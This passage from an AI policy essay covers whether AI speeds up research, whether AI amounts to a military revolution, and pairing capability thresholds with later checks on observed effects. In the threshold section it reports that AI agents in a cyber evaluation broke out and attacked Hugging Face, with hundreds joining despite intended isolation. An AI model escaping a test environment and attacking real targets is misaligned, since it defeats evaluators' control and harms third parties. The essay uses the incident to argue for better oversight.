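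Research can also slow down because AI uses up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may fill many baskets on the first day and almost none on the second. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues note that if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, further work can at most double that part's efficiency. A model could do extremely well on such tasks and cause a short burst of progress, after which the parts it cannot improve would limit the rate of progress.

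Amdahl's law assumes that people keep the same process. Over time they can redesign it, as the company did with review, so an effect that is small in the first year may grow later.

### AI as a military revolution

Military affairs have no monthly counts of output. Armies can run exercises, but they fight major wars rarely and against different enemies. People who ask whether AI is bringing a military revolution therefore have to decide what else to accept as evidence.

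Daniels (2022), in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, looked for the four components that Krepinevich named: new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating, and changed organisations. He found rapid but uneven progress in the technology. The United States and China were building AI into some of their systems, but neither had reorganised its forces around AI, and their plans for fighting had largely stayed the same. He concluded that AI was unlikely to transform warfare in the near term.

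Daniels's assessment appeared three months before GPT-4, so it cannot settle what AI is doing to armed forces now. His indicators are still useful because an observer can check them in peacetime. Early ones include learning methods that need less computing power and systems whose decisions soldiers can understand. Later ones include dependable testing at scale and official doctrine for training and fighting with AI. Daniels counts an army that buys AI but keeps fighting the same way as evidence against a revolution, however good the software is.

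These indicators measure adoption, so they don't show whether armies that adopt AI fight better. Daniels partly settles this by definition, since he describes a revolution as a change that makes earlier ways of operating obsolete. As evidence, he writes that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, but the Americans gained a decisive advantage by finding a better way to organise and use them. But this example, like Krepinevich's, is a success chosen with hindsight.

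Ding and Dafoe (*Engines of Power*, 2021) expect a much slower process. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the computer, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses, and depends on changes in other technologies. Factories gained little energy efficiency from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their power systems to give each machine its own motor.

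They argue that the same pattern holds for armies. The electric dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884, but electricity took many decades to spread through the armed forces. They used it for wireless, searchlights, submarine engines and aiming guns, and it helped industry produce more for war. A review of 60 cases of military innovation does not mention electricity, which suggests that people easily overlook an effect spread across so many uses.

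Ding and Dafoe would therefore consider more than the army. They predict that the countries that benefit most will be those with many engineers and a strong civilian industry in the technology. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and it could not take full advantage of electrification. To test whether industry was the reason, they also examine how well Russia kept up with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology. If Russia was just as far behind in submarines, its weakness in electricity may have had a more general cause.

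A country that has rewritten its doctrine for AI but has few AI engineers would look promising on Daniels' indicators and weak on Ding and Dafoe's. It would count against Ding and Dafoe if such countries gained large advantages quickly, or if countries with strong AI industries gained little after several decades.

The expected delay makes the claim hard to test soon. Someone who looked for military effects ten years after the dynamo would probably have found few and could have dismissed electricity too early. But supporters of any technology can explain a lack of results by saying it needs more time, so the claim needs intermediate predictions, such as how widely AI should have spread across military branches by a given year.

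The historical examples also suffer from selection bias. General-purpose technologies are defined partly by becoming widespread, so the examples include only technologies that succeeded. They can show how long such a transformation takes, but not how often a promising technology brings one. When Ding and Dafoe write that AI will "plausibly" cause a profound military transformation, they are predicting that AI will be one of the successes, like electricity.

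### Pairing an early threshold with a later check

Effects can also come before a developer says that a threshold may have been reached. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, several weeks before OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

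A regulator could respond by pairing a task-defined threshold with a later check on observed effects. When a model crossed the threshold, its developer would have to add safeguards at once. Observers would look for a named effect at fixed intervals, whether or not any model had crossed. Company policies already contain similar parts. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement has a leading and a lagging indicator, and Anthropic's research threshold can be met through ability or through acceleration. But in both policies, either part is enough to meet the threshold. In the paired version, the threshold would trigger safeguards, and the check would test whether the threshold was in the right place.

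| | Effect observed | No effect observed |
|---|---|---|
| Model past the threshold | the causal claim gains support | look for bottlenecks, delays or safeguards that worked |
| No model past the threshold | stop the harm, then look for a missed ability or a threshold set too high | keep testing and observing |

The early threshold can detect a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. This matters most when the harm would be irreversible, because a check on effects would come too late. It also detects a model whose effect is temporarily limited. For example, if AI systems can do most research tasks but human review keeps the overall pace down, the pace could rise quickly once a company automates the review.

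Comparing test results with later effects can show what the tests left out. Users may find better elicitation methods than the testers did, many agents may achieve together what one cannot, or a widely used model below the threshold may do more damage than a stronger one that few people can use. The comparison can also show that a threshold has little connection to its supposed effect. If several models passed a test and research did not speed up in the following years, the test might measure something that does not limit research.

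A period without serious attacks does not necessarily show that a capability threshold is too low. If a model crosses a cyber threshold, its developer adds safeguards, and no serious attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Counting blocked attempts and comparing targets with strong and weak protection would help observers tell which explanation is right. A regulator who looked only at completed attacks might make the dangerous mistake of removing safeguards that were working.

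Checking whether measured ability predicts very rare harms would take far too long if only completed disasters counted, so the check should include smaller events that come earlier in the same chain. The break-in at Hugging Face during an evaluation is one example. It shows that agents can get out of a test and reach a real target, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

The effect must also be attributable to AI. The company that He and colleagues studied looks twice as productive in the raw figures but only about 1.5 times in the adjusted ones, so a regulator checking for doubled output could find that the company passed or fell short, depending on the figures used. The regulator should choose the comparison group and the calculation in advance. It should also choose a measure that companies do not already use as a target, or at least one that outsiders can check against another measure,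 such as pull requests against releases.

When to check for effects depends on the field. Researchers could check software output after six months and again after a year, but the military effects of a general-purpose technology might take decades to appear. A single early check could detect a fast effect but could not rule out a slow one.

Pairing an early threshold with a later check for effects is worth the extra work if the early threshold can trigger action by itself. If developers could postpone safeguards until the later check confirmed an effect, the pair would work like a threshold defined by effects and have the same delay. Pairing also requires information that companies now mostly keep private, including internal measures of research speed and reports of incidents during testing.
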